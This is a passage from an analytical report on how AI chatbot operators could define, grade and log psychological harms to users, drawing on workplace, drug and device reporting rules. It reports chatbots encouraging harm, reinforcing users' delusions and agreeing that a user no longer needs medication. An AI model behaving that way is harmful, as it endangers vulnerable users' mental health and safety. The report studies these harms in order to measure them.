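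Users' accounts differed considerably from those of relatives. The raters found a loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, in 60% of second-hand accounts and 22% of first-hand ones. Belief in the AI's consciousness appeared in 46% of second-hand accounts and 17% of first-hand ones, and the gap was even wider for isolation. But users were far more likely to report that the chatbot had encouraged harm (21% against 1%), perhaps because they had seen the conversations.

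Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher rates in second-hand accounts. People who have lost insight can't easily report their own delusions, and relatives may write mainly about the most severe or conspicuous cases. The form for relatives also had no question about earlier diagnoses, so it makes little sense to compare the 55% of users with a psychiatric diagnosis to the 9% in second-hand accounts. The two groups described different people, so neither set of accounts can be used to check the other. Even so, an operator that accepted reports only from account holders would probably miss many of the most deluded people.

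The two raters read the same text, so their disagreements were about how to interpret it. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agreed beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of accounts on which they agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by handing out their ratings at random in the same proportions, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Morrin and colleagues calculated it before the third rater stepped in:

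| What the raters looked for | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| Harm encouraged by the chatbot | 83.8% | 0.44 |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

Raw agreement makes ratings of rare events look more reliable than they are, as the last row shows. The raters agreed on harm to others in 93.5% of accounts, more often than they agreed on hospital admission, yet the kappa is only 0.27. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. Two raters who write "not mentioned" for nearly every account will agree nearly every time, even if neither has read the accounts. The raters disagreed about 12 of the 185 accounts, and only five were finally counted as describing harm to others.

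A death or a hospital admission leaves evidence outside the person's mind, and a relative can report it in one sentence. Delusions are harder to identify because a brief account may not mention how firmly the person held the belief. The reader needs to know the person's whole history to recognise a first illness. However, the perfect agreement score for suicide is based on only four deaths. A high kappa also does not make an account true, because two raters can agree about a false statement.

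An operator that works from short reports could log a hospital admission as the reporter states it, but should mark a delusion as suspected until a clinician's opinion or the chat log supports it. The operator's staff should read the conversation to find out whether the chatbot encouraged harm, instead of relying on someone's summary.

Clinical notes may be easier to classify than survey responses. Bergson and colleagues report that their raters agreed 86.1% of the time but give no kappa. If both raters used the three categories in about the same proportions as the final totals, kappa would be roughly 0.8.

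### Signs in conversations are not diagnosed events

Operators can also search their chat logs without waiting for anyone to report a problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, each week, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It estimates that the last group overlaps with the first two.

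OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the conversations that matter. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 5 in 10,000 users are psychotic or manic in a given week, and a detector finds four of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Out of every 10,000 users, it would flag about 14, and about ten of those would be well. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimates, so nobody outside the company can make this calculation for ChatGPT.

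The company published a figure of between 71% and 77% for how often its clinicians agreed on whether the chatbot's responses were desirable. It doesn't measure agreement on whether users were psychotic, suicidal or dependent, and it isn't corrected for chance.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week but did not update the company's October estimates. Multiplying the old rates by the new total would give 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. That assumes that neither the users nor the chatbot had changed since October, and OpenAI had already cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

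Even a perfect detector of signs in conversations could not establish that a user is ill. A user who writes about voices and secret messages may be psychotic, but may also be drafting a novel or asking how to help a brother. Another may have had schizophrenia for twenty years and be no worse than usual. Someone who is manic for six weeks can appear in six of the weekly estimates, but a case log would record one episode.

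Bergson and colleagues describe their finding that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 0.013% of mental health patients as converging with OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. The comparison is weak because their figure is the share of patients at a single medical centre whose notes happened to mention a problem over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all ChatGPT users with possible signs of one in a single week.

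### How researchers recoded the antidepressant trials

The FDA had a similar problem with vague labels in 2003. Meyer (2010) reports that the agency noticed hints of increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in paediatric trials of the antidepressant paroxetine, and asked for data on eight other antidepressants. According to *Duty to Warn*, the trials had coded suicidal events inconsistently, so totals based on their labels would have combined different kinds of events. The FDA commissioned researchers at Columbia University to reclassify the events.

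Posner and Oquendo, in *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*, describe how independent experts classified 427 adverse events that drug companies had identified in 25 trials. Three of the nine experts rated each event, without knowing whether the patient had taken the drug or a placebo. They separated suicidal events (deaths, attempts, preparations and thoughts) from other events, such as accidents and self-injury without any wish to die. If a description contained too little information, they could classify the event as indeterminate. The FDA based its main analysis on the clearly suicidal events, then added the indeterminate ones to see whether the result held.

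Posner told a workshop that the companies had misclassified about a third of the events, according to the National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials*. Consistent categories let the FDA pool the trials. In patients under 18, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 2.2 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.6). The FDA required a boxed warning about children and adolescents in 2004 and extended it to young adults in 2007.

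None of the young patients in these trials had died by suicide. Thomas Laughren, who directed the FDA's psychiatry division, told the workshop that the analyses therefore could not show whether antidepressants affected deaths. Gail Griffith, a patient representative who had supported the warning, later regretted doing so, partly because news reports blurred the differences between suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and death. Recording all three as "self-harm" in a chatbot log could cause the same confusion.

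The experts could reclassify events only because the companies still had written descriptions of them. An operator that records a brother's letter only as a ticked box marked "mental health" can't reclassify it later, so it should keep his words as well as its own label. Reclassifying also can't recover an event that nobody wrote down. Posner acknowledged that patients on a real drug may report more side effects of every kind, which gives them more chances to mention a suicidal thought. Laughren doubted that this explained the result, because it should have affected patients of all ages, but the extra risk appeared mainly in the young.

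### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Psychiatrists who want to recognise a separate condition argue that naming it would lead them to look for it. Au Yeung and colleagues compare it with gaming disorder, which drew attention to problem gaming after the two main diagnostic manuals included it, one of them only as a condition for further study. Agreed criteria would also let researchers in different countries count the same thing, and official recognition might put pressure on companies.

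In the cases reported so far, delusions are the main symptom, hallucinations are rare, and the jumbled speech typical of some psychoses is not prominent. People withdraw from friends and family but are intensely sociable with the chatbot. People have long had delusions about technology, but chatbots are new in that they reply to the delusion and help to elaborate it.

The opposing argument is that psychiatrists can already diagnose these patients. Some fit the category of acute and transient psychotic disorder, and others have had a relapse of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. On this view, the chatbot is one of the stresses in a patient's life, which clinicians already consider when they explain an episode. It may have supplied the subject of the delusion without causing it. Au Yeung and colleagues add that the known cases are a biased sample, since journalists and medical journals prefer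 dramatic ones. People who read about "AI psychosis" online, or hear about it from a chatbot, might also reinterpret their experiences to match the label.

Critics also consider the label too narrow. People use it for mania without psychosis and for emotional dependence, but it leaves out cases such as a chatbot endlessly reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a broader category that covers any unintended negative cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric outcome associated in time with the use of a digital system. The association need not be causal, which suits a first log entry. But the category includes "epistemic overreliance", or trusting a chatbot too much, so a large share of ordinary users could count as cases unless there is a severity threshold.

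A reporting rule can work without settling the dispute over whether "AI psychosis" exists as a condition. The operator can record the symptoms in standard psychiatric terms and the chatbot use in a separate field, with no entry for "AI psychosis". If researchers later agree that the condition exists, they can search old records for the combination. If operators record only the label, nobody will be able to tell later which patients were delusional, which were manic and which were merely infatuated.

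### When a relapse counts as a second event

An operator also needs to know when one event ends and another begins. Under OSHA's rule for workplace injuries, a case is new if the worker has never had a recorded injury or illness of the same type in the same part of the body. It is also new if the worker had recovered completely and something at work then brought the symptoms back.

Zaidman's *Recordkeeping 201* explains to Minnesota employers that the rule treats chronic illnesses in two ways. Advanced asbestosis gets worse even if the worker is never exposed to asbestos again, so the employer logs it once and updates that entry. Occupational asthma can disappear until the next exposure, so the employer logs each attack triggered by work as a new case.

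Bipolar disorder and schizophrenia can return without any outside cause, but a stress such as lost sleep can also set off an episode. The asthma rule seems the better one to adapt for chatbots. A relapse would be a new case if the earlier symptoms had gone and the person had used the chatbot again before the symptoms returned. Whether the chatbot helped cause the relapse could wait for the decision about causation.

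Complete recovery is harder to adapt. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as being "fully healed or cured", and adds that symptoms that disappear one day and return the next are strong evidence that the injury has not healed. Few psychiatrists would call bipolar disorder cured, so a literal reading would count all of a person's episodes as one lifelong case.

An OSHA letter reproduced by the law firm Constangy (2005) suggests a more practical test. It concerned a worker who had received cortisone injections for carpal tunnel syndrome. The main questions were whether the symptoms had disappeared after the injections and whether new duties were at least one cause of their return. By the same reasoning, someone whose symptoms disappear on medication has recovered. Operators could take the minimum gap between separate events from DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, which requires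 at least two months between separate episodes of major depression.

The operator never logged the woman's manic episode in her twenties, so her six weeks of nightly conversations led to a new case. If she recovered on medication, returned to the chatbot five months later and became manic again, that would be a second case. If she relapsed without using the chatbot, there would be no new entry. If she had never stopped believing that the chatbot had chosen her, the operator would add the later events to the first entry.

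To apply this rule, the operator would have to recognise her even if she came back under a new account, and know that she had recovered. The raters at King's College London reached a kappa of only 0.35 when judging recovery from written accounts, so a reporting form should include a direct question about when the symptoms stopped.

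## Deciding how serious the harm must be

Once an operator has established what happened to a user, it must decide whether the event was serious enough to log. In about a third of the accounts in Chandra and colleagues' survey, the effects of a bad experience with a chatbot lasted only a few days. Logging all of these would make the psychotic episodes and suicide attempts hard to find.

### OSHA's six criteria

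The most detailed threshold to borrow from is the one for American employers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria*, they must log a work-related injury or illness if it meets any of six criteria. A 2026 ruling in a case involving ExxonMobil read these criteria as physical, but most of them have a psychological equivalent:

| OSHA's criterion | Closest test for a chatbot user | Does it survive? |
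|---|---|---|
| Death | Death, including by suicide | Yes |
| Days away from work | Days when the person could not work, study or care for others | Yes, but one day is too few |
| Restricted work or transfer to another job | Giving up something the person used to do every week | Partly, because a chatbot user has no employer to set the restriction |
| Medical treatment beyond first aid | A psychiatric prescription or a course of therapy | Yes, with a new boundary between first aid and treatment |
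| Loss of consciousness | None | No |
| A significant injury or illness diagnosed by a health professional | A diagnosis from a short list, such as a first episode of psychosis or mania | Yes, with a new list |

OSHA measures time away from work in calendar days rather than missed shifts, starting the day after the injury, and lets employers stop counting at 180. Calendar days suit chatbot users because many of them, such as pensioners and stay-at-home parents, have no shifts to miss. But a single lost day would be too low a threshold, since anyone who stays up all night talking to a chatbot might miss work the next morning. OSHA also requires employers to count days when a doctor told someone to stay home, even if that person came to work anyway. The same rule would cover chatbot users who keep working because they can't afford unpaid leave.

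OSHA considers work restricted when an employer or doctor keeps someone from a routine function of the job, meaning anything the person does at least once a week. Nobody assigns duties to a chatbot user, but the weekly test is still useful because relatives can easily tell whether the user has stopped cooking or going to choir practice. OSHA does not count employees who still perform all their usual tasks but get less done. The same rule would exclude a user who talks to a chatbot all night and is exhausted every day but keeps up their usual activities.

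OSHA requires employers to log any loss of consciousness, however brief. Losing touch with reality is perhaps the nearest psychological equivalent, but an operator can't establish it without a clinician, so it belongs under diagnosed illnesses. OSHA's list of those consists of cancer, chronic irreversible disease, broken bones and punctured eardrums, which are included because doctors sometimes recommend neither treatment nor time off when they first diagnose them. Similarly, a chatbot operator's list should include a first psychotic episode, because the patient may refuse medication and have no job to miss.

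### When support becomes treatment

OSHA defines first aid by a closed list of 14 treatments, including bandages, eye patches and drinking fluids for heat stress. None is for a psychological condition. But under a separate clause, visits to a health professional "solely for observation or counseling" do not count as medical treatment.

OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements* (2001) explains why employers don't have to log a case for counselling alone. The American Ambulance Association had asked for an exemption for the counselling that ambulance services offer crews after traumatic calls, so that employers would have no reason to withhold it. OSHA agreed, noting that employers often provide counselling to large groups and that the counsellors sometimes have little training. Employers would still have to log the case if the worker also received a prescription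 or missed work.

By this reasoning, a call to a crisis hotline is first aid. OSHA describes first aid as usually simple, short care that people with little training can give to keep a condition from getting worse until treatment is available. A message from the chatbot with the hotline's number is an even smaller step. The crisis referrals that California and at least four other states want operators to count are therefore mostly first aid, which OSHA keeps out of its log unless the case meets another criterion.

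A single counselling session would not count as treatment either. But if counselling never counts, a user could have six months of weekly talking therapy for depression without meeting the treatment criterion. That makes little sense for illnesses that clinicians often treat by talking.

NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* sets a better boundary for psychological harm. English health services grade distress as low if it needs at most one visit to a doctor or clinic, moderate if it needs a course of treatment lasting less than six months, and severe if the treatment takes longer. The grades also depend on how long the distress disrupts normal activities and on whether it leads to a new diagnosis or makes an existing illness significantly worse. Staff don't need a formal diagnosis to choose a grade, and they can change the grade when they learn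 more.

The scheme's grades can overlap because an incident needs to meet only one of a grade's conditions. For example, someone who needs no treatment but can't manage normal activities for seven months would qualify as both low and severe. An operator that borrows these grades should add a rule that the highest one applies.

OSHA counts a case as treated once a health professional writes a prescription, even if the patient never fills it. The patient's refusal doesn't change the professional's judgement that the case needed treatment, and many people would resent an employer asking whether they had taken their medicine. Both reasons for counting the prescription also apply to chatbots. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a hidden truth may see no need for medication, and would probably resent such questions even more from the chatbot's operator than from an employer.

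### "Serious" drug reactions and device incidents

Drug regulators call an adverse event serious if it causes death, threatens life, requires hospital admission or leads to disability or a birth defect. The US drug safety rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also include "substantial disruption of the ability to conduct normal life functions". That wording is broader than OSHA's because it covers people without jobs. Seriousness depends on the outcome rather than the intensity, so a night of terror that passes by morning is usually not serious.

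The drug definition also includes important medical events, which in a clinician's judgement may endanger the patient and require treatment to prevent one of the other outcomes. Developing drug dependency is one example, so drug regulators already accept that dependence can be serious before anyone has died or gone to hospital. The disadvantage is that this judgement needs someone with medical training.

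Medical device rules are less useful here, since most delusions don't meet the FDA's definition of a serious injury. Britain's standard of "serious deterioration" in health is at least relative to the person's own earlier condition. A man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years could qualify if he had been stable and then became much worse. The operator would need to know how he was before, and could often learn more about that from a relative than from a chat log.

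### Opposite choices in Australia and Britain

Australia has recently extended its model workplace law to psychological harm. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, drafts the model law, which binds employers only where a state, territory or the federal government adopts it. According to Safe Work Australia's *Notifiable incidents, extended absences and suicides* (2025), employers would have to notify the regulator of a worker's suicide or attempted suicide if it had any of several listed links to work. They would also have to report any physical or psychological injury or illness arising from the business that keeps a worker away for at least 15 consecutive calendar days.

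The absence rule addresses a weakness of incident reporting. Safe Work Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) notes that regulators hear less about harm that builds up through repeated exposure, or that doesn't look serious at first. Most known delusions involving chatbots developed gradually. The employer doesn't have to judge how serious the illness is, because the duty to notify depends on the length of the absence. If a doctor expects the absence to last 15 days, the employer must notify the regulator without waiting for the 15 days to pass. But the rule doesn't cover workers who come back on lighter duties or shorter hours before the fifteenth day.

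British employers have no such duty. Their reporting rules, known as RIDDOR, come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator. HSE's *Examples of reportable incidents* excludes suicide and self-harm because "there is no accident causing the death or injury". It also excludes post-traumatic stress disorder, even after a single event, and stress, which usually results from prolonged pressure and many factors. In one example, an employee takes two weeks off sick after a customer or colleague verbally abuses her, and her employer does not have to report it. Her absence is one day short of the Australian threshold, but even a third week off would not make it reportable in Britain.

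HSE's reasons would exclude nearly every harm that people attribute to chatbots, since a conversation is not an accident in HSE's sense and most of the delusions had no single cause. Britain's device regulator, by contrast, accepts that purely psychological harm can be reportable.

The British exclusions look likely to stay. HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) proposes adding 13 diseases to the list, but Wesby (2026) notes in *RIDDOR reform* that the proposals still exclude mental health. The campaign group FACK (2026) had asked HSE to start with suicides in the workplace. The group reports that HSE refused on the grounds that coroners' inquests and their Scottish equivalents already deal with such deaths.

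HSE's consultation undermines that defence. HSE argues for making the lung disease silicosis reportable because by the time a coroner's report reaches it, "it is too late", and the same is true of a suicide. HSE's figures on over-reporting are a better argument for caution. In 2024/25, 7,742 reports, or 8.2% of the total, described incidents that were not reportable, which HSE attributes to employers misunderstanding the rules. Terms such as "distress" and "dependence" would be harder to apply than "injury", which HSE now plans to define.

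### Testing thresholds on 185 accounts

The accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed show roughly what different thresholds would capture. The percentages describe this self-selected sample, not chatbot users in general. Outcomes left out of an account may still have happened.

| Threshold | Accounts that meet it | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 4 | The worst outcome, which only other people can report | Everyone who survived |
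| Hospital admission | 39 (21.1%) | Crises that led to hospital care | At least 63 of the 102 accounts with delusions |
| Seen by a health professional | 55 (29.7%) | Illness treated outside hospital, but also single visits | At least 47 of the 102 accounts with delusions |
| Job loss | 31 (16.8%) | A lasting loss of functioning | Students, pensioners, unemployed people and anyone with a patient employer |
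| Relationship breakdown | 61 (33.0%) | Harm to the family as well as the user | People who were already alone |
| Isolation | 105 (56.8%) | Slow withdrawal without a diagnosis | People who are ill but still see friends and family |

The "at least" figures come from subtraction. Even if all 55 people reported to have seen a health professional had delusions, 47 of the 102 accounts of delusions would still not mention one. A threshold based on treatment would therefore miss nearly half of the delusion cases, and possibly more, unless the reports left out some visits.

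The rows overlap, so they can't be added. A rule that covered deaths, admissions and job losses would include at least 39 accounts (21%), if everyone who died or lost a job had also been in hospital, and at most 74 (40%), if nobody had more than one of these outcomes.

Isolation is the most common outcome but the least certain. It appeared in 84.4% of accounts from relatives and other observers and in 30.5% of accounts from users. The observers' form included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and "a little" was one of the possible answers. An operator that recorded isolation would have to specify how much contact the person had lost and for how long.

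The researchers did not count days of lost work or study, so the accounts can't test Australia's 15-day rule directly. But they suggest that the duration of symptoms would be a poor substitute. Among the 84 accounts that gave a duration, the median was four months, and about three-quarters reported at least six weeks. A rule that covered any symptoms lasting 15 days would cover nearly all of these people, including those who carried on with their lives.

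### Grief, dependence and people who avoid doctors

Users can also be distressed when a companion chatbot disappears. In February 2023, Replika's operator removed erotic role-play from its companion characters, and many users described the change as the loss of a partner. The rules for marketed drugs support treating such distress as a possible adverse event, since the Code of Federal Regulations counts events "occurring from drug withdrawal" as adverse events. The comparison is inexact because patients usually stop a drug one at a time, while an operator can withdraw a character from everyone on the same day.

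Suppose an operator withdraws a character that a widower has talked to every evening for two years. He cries and sleeps badly for a week but keeps going to work. This is grief, and an operator that recorded it would have to record similar reactions from most of the character's devoted users. If two months later he no longer leaves the house, he has lost the ability to live normally, and the operator should record the harm.

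Counting every grieving user would also give operators a reason to keep harmful characters running. An operator that withdrew a character because it had been reinforcing delusions could appear more dangerous in the statistics than a competitor that left a similar one running.

When many users write in at once, the operator could also follow NHS England's practice for incidents that affect more than ten patients. Staff can enter the details of one patient with the most serious harm and describe the rest, including their number, in the text. The operator should still make a separate entry for anyone who attempts suicide or goes to hospital, because a single entry for a withdrawn character could hide several emergencies.

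Dependence is harder to judge because it may have no clear beginning. Over a year, a student might go from using a chatbot for an hour a day to using it for most of the night. She drops her friends, quits her choir and gets lower marks, but she still passes her exams. She doesn't see a doctor or miss work, so hardly any of OSHA's criteria apply to her.

Morrin and colleagues' definition of compulsive chatbot use would fit her. They counted use as compulsive if the person had impaired control over it and either put it ahead of other activities or continued despite recognising the harm. They found compulsive use in 24 accounts, 20 of them written by the users. Relatives may notice the withdrawal but not the failed attempts to stop, so an operator should ask users directly about those attempts.

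Attachment alone should not be enough to make a case recordable, because someone can be strongly attached to a chatbot and otherwise well. The student's case becomes recordable when she has both lost control of her chatbot use and given up things she used to do every week.

People who refuse care are the hardest to cover. For example, a man might sleep two hours a night and hardly eat because he believes a chatbot has given him a mission, yet refuse to see a doctor even when his sister begs him to. OSHA's treatment criterion wouldn't cover him, because no professional has examined him or recommended treatment.

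Australia's amended definition of a serious injury or illness covers conditions that would ordinarily require immediate hospital treatment, whether or not the person receives it. Safe Work Australia intends this to include people who live too far from a hospital, people whose condition nobody recognised as serious and people who refuse treatment. A manager can apply this test to a crushed hand more easily than an AI operator's support staff can apply it to an email from a user's worried sister. The operator would need a clinician to read her description and judge whether someone in that state would ordinarily need immediate hospital treatment.

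### Treatment or lost functioning

The argument for a treatment threshold is that treatment leaves records and a professional has usually judged it necessary. Readers of short accounts also agree more often on whether someone was admitted to hospital than on whether they had delusions. When OSHA revised its rule on recording workplace injuries and illnesses in 2001, it kept a simple list of first aid treatments because it expected employers and clinicians to interpret a looser definition differently, which would make the statistics inconsistent.

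Some employers objected at the time that treatment is a poor guide to severity. The manufacturer Caterpillar told OSHA that people may receive medical treatment for trivial injuries and little or none for significant ones. This weakness is serious for psychological harm, because people often go without care when they can't afford it, face a long wait or don't believe they are ill. If operators counted only treated cases, a chatbot would appear safer in places where its users had less access to psychiatrists.

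A treatment threshold can also discourage treatment. The TIMEC group of companies warned OSHA that some employers might not take injured workers to a doctor, to avoid creating a recordable case. Chatbot operators don't arrange their users' medical care, but many of their chatbots suggest seeing a professional. If an operator's count of reportable harms rose every time a user followed that advice, the operator would have a reason to give it less often.

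Measures of functioning, such as whether someone has stopped working or looking after their children, don't depend on access to care, and a relative can report them without knowing any psychiatry. However, people lose jobs and partners for many reasons, and the operator has no attendance records to check. Even employers, who have those records, often leave cases out of their injury and illness logs. OSHA's audits for 1996 to 1998 found that the workplaces it examined had left out between 10% and 14% of cases each year.

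A rule that accepts *either* treatment or lost functioning is better. It lets in more cases that turn out to have other causes, but the operator still has to decide how strong the link to the chatbot is. If the rule required treatment, the operator would never assess that link for people who hadn't seen a doctor.

### A two-level threshold

Operators could use a lower threshold for their own log and a higher one for reports to an authority. An event would be severe enough to record if at least one of these applied:

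- A health professional prescribed or changed psychiatric medication or recommended a course of therapy, whether or not the person followed the advice.
- A clinician diagnosed a new mental illness or a marked worsening of an old one.
- For more than seven days in a row, the person could not work, study, care for others or keep up most of their usual weekly activities.
- The person lost control of their chatbot use and gave up regular activities or relationships because of it.

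It would be severe enough to report if at least one of these applied:

- The person died, attempted suicide or was otherwise in danger of dying.
- The person went into hospital, or was in a state that would ordinarily require it.
- For 15 days in a row, the person could not work, study or care for others.
- A clinician judged that the person needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.

Every reportable event would also be recordable. The seven-day limit comes from Britain, where employers must report injuries that keep a worker from normal duties for longer than that. The 15-day limit comes from Australia. The last condition in the second list adapts the "important medical event" category from the drug rules and could cover severe dependence.

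In the invented case, the woman's manic episode is recordable because a doctor treated her. It is reportable if she was unable to work for 15 days, or if her doctor thought she would have ended up in hospital without treatment. Her brother mentions neither in his letter, so the operator would have to write back and ask.

One objection to the scheme is that a chatbot operator may have to question a user's family to find out how serious the harm was. An Australian employer can see that a worker is absent, but an operator may see only that someone is using the product more or has stopped using it. Some relatives will find the questions intrusive, and many reports would remain incomplete.

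Lost functioning also depends on money and circumstances. A delivery driver who is paid by the job may work through a depression that would put an office worker on sick leave for a month. Counting the days off that a doctor recommended helps only if the driver has seen a doctor. The limits are also arbitrary, since an illness doesn't suddenly become serious on the fifteenth day. But a fixed number makes operators' figures comparable, and a short but dangerous episode can still qualify under the other conditions.

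The most troubling gap in the proposed thresholds is that the log might omit people who think about suicide but tell no clinician and carry on with their lives. Morrin and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 11 accounts and suicide attempts in three. Operators could close the gap by recording suicidal thoughts whenever a user or relative reports them as a harm. Recording every automated alert as well would overwhelm the log, given how many ChatGPT users OpenAI estimates show signs of suicidal thinking each week.

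## Deciding how strong the link to the chatbot must be

The woman's manic episode was severe enough to record, but the operator would log it only if its link to the chatbot was also close enough. Her brother is certain of the link. Her doctor may never have asked about it. Existing systems accept very different kinds of evidence, from mere timing to the judgment of a court:

| Standard | Where it applies | What it misses | False alarms |
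|---|---|---|---|
| The event followed use | Adverse events in drug trials | Only events that nobody notices | Nearly everything, if the product is popular |
| Someone suspects a link | Spontaneous reports about drugs on sale | Harms that nobody connects with the product | Many, especially after news coverage |
| The product may have contributed | Medical device reports to the FDA | Harms that the company's reviewers wrongly dismiss | Fewer, but still common |
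| A qualified professional says it contributed | OSHA's mental illness rule, until July 2026 | People who see no clinician or keep the opinion private | Few, if the clinician looked for other causes |
| It would not have happened otherwise | OSHA's test for the worsening of an old illness | Cases with several plausible causes | Few |
| A court finds it a substantial factor | Wrongful death lawsuits | Everyone who doesn't sue, settles or is still waiting | Fewest |

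In the hypothetical example from the discussion of thresholds, 1,000 users suffer a serious psychological event, and the chatbot contributed to 100 of those events. A rule based on timing alone would make all 1,000 events reportable. It would catch every true case, but 900 of the reports would be false alarms. The rule based on suspicion would miss 10 of the 100 true cases, and the rule that required waiting for a clinician would miss 70.

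The standards differ in how much the product must have contributed and in who must be convinced. OSHA told employers that depression was recordable even if stress at work was just one contributing factor, but only if a qualified professional said so, which is a harder test to meet. Similarly, under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. A court's finding is hard to obtain because of the evidence and time it takes, not because the product must have played an especially large part.

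### Why the workplace presumption doesn't transfer

Under OSHA's *Determination of work-relatedness*, an injury or illness is work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated an existing condition. The work environment includes anywhere employees work or have to be for their job, along with the equipment and materials they use. OSHA presumes the link to work when the harm results from an event or exposure in that environment, so an employer can leave the case out only if an exception applies.

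A slide in OSHA's *Federal Agency Injury and Illness Recordkeeping* limits the presumption to cases where something at work is a "discernable cause" of the harm. Work need not be the sole or main cause, as OSHA explained to a lawyer in 2004, but if a clerk faints at her desk solely because of an illness she brought from home, the case is not work-related. The weight given to location alone has been in doubt since 2001, when OSHA settled a lawsuit by the National Association of Manufacturers. EHS Today's *Questions Raised by Settlement of OSHA's Recordkeeping Rule Lawsuit* (2001) raised the question of whether the agency had backed away from its "geographic presumption".

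Even a weak presumption of a link needs a boundary. A refinery can use its fence, but people use chatbots in bed, on the bus and at work, often every day for months. If an operator presumed a link whenever someone became ill during a period of use, it would have to log nearly every psychotic episode among its regular users, including those that would have happened anyway.

OSHA's rule for people who work at home is a better model because it doesn't rely on location. An injury at home counts as work-related only if it happens during paid work and results directly from doing that work, rather than from the home environment. Dropping a box of work documents on your foot counts, but tripping over the dog while rushing to answer a work call or being electrocuted by faulty wiring in the house does not.

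For a chatbot, the harm should be linked to the conversation. If a man stops taking his medication after the chatbot agrees that he no longer needs it, the harm comes from what the chatbot wrote. If he falls downstairs while typing to it, his injury is unrelated to the conversation. A user who loses sleep during six weeks of harmless late-night chats falls between these two cases. An operator should count that as a possible link too, because the hours a product keeps people awake are part of how they use it.

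### The exceptions would remove the worst cases

Several of OSHA's nine exceptions would seriously weaken a reporting rule for chatbots if a legislator copied them. One excludes injuries that are "intentionally self-inflicted", which would remove suicides and suicide attempts. Another excludes mental illness unless the employee voluntarily gives the employer a suitably qualified professional's opinion that the illness is work-related, which would remove most delusions, manic episodes and depressions. An operator could then lawfully leave out of its log nearly all the events that led people to ask for one.

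A third exception covers harm that results solely from voluntary participation in a wellness programme or a recreational activity. OSHA wrote it for activities such as blood donation and racquetball. But using a companion chatbot is also voluntary, and most people do it for recreation or to feel better, so an operator's lawyers could argue that the exception covers almost any case.

These exclusions make more sense for employers. When OSHA issued the mental illness rule in 2001, it cited the difficulty of detecting, diagnosing and verifying such illnesses, and told employers they had no duty to seek out information about them. Few workers would want a supervisor asking about their depression. Making the opinion voluntary protected workers' privacy and let them decide whether to disclose an illness.

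With chatbots, that protection would work against the people it is meant for. Someone who believes a chatbot has chosen her for a mission is unlikely to ask a psychiatrist for a letter blaming it, and someone who has died cannot ask. A reporting rule therefore has to accept reports from relatives and clinicians, and protect privacy by limiting what the operator stores and who can see it.

### The ExxonMobil case

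A dispute over one worker's diagnosis shows how the professional standard works when the party that must report doesn't want to. In *Acting Secretary of Labor v. Exxon Mobil Baytown Refinery*, Administrative Law Judge Calhoun describes how a pipe ruptured at ExxonMobil's refinery in Baytown, Texas, early on December 23, 2021, while contractors were replacing bolts. The explosion injured three of them and started a fire that burned for about eight hours.

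A process technician, whom the court papers call Employee 2, was driving past with a colleague about a quarter of a mile away. He was not a firefighter, but he knew where the valves were. He put on borrowed protective gear and led the fire crew into the burning unit to close the valves feeding the fire. After half an hour in an ambulance, he went back in because one bypass was still open. He later testified that he had never before been unsure whether he would get out of a situation alive.

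Two clinical social workers, his family doctor and a psychologist each diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The first social worker waited to make the diagnosis because the symptoms must last more than a month. The psychologist, Chelsea McCann, interviewed him for an hour and then tested him for two more, partly with measures designed to detect exaggeration.

ExxonMobil decided that the social workers and the family doctor were not qualified under OSHA's rule. It accepted McCann's qualifications but not her conclusion, and asked the employee to see a psychologist it had chosen, Heather Joppich. He refused. In his view, he had already provided a second opinion, because he had found McCann through the company's assistance programme after ExxonMobil objected to his first social worker.

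The company sent Joppich the worker's file instead. Its summary described the event as "a release and fire" and the worker's actions that night as within his training. Joppich's report repeated the company's statement that the worker had done such things "many times", although he had never worn full firefighting gear before. Two days after the date on the file, Joppich reported that there was no evidence of PTSD. A company doctor then reviewed the case, reading a summary of Joppich's opinion but not the opinion itself, and agreed with him, and ExxonMobil left the illness out of its log.

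The workers' union reported the employer to OSHA, which proposed a $2,072 penalty for failing to record the illnesses of Employee 2 and two colleagues. Calhoun upheld only Employee 2's case and set the penalty at $691. Joppich had never met Employee 2, and she testified that she would not consider a records review a sufficient second opinion. Her review also came too late, because he was already in treatment. Under OSHA's guidance, an employer can rely on a conflicting opinion only if both professionals judged the condition at the same stage.

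#### What the appeals court decided

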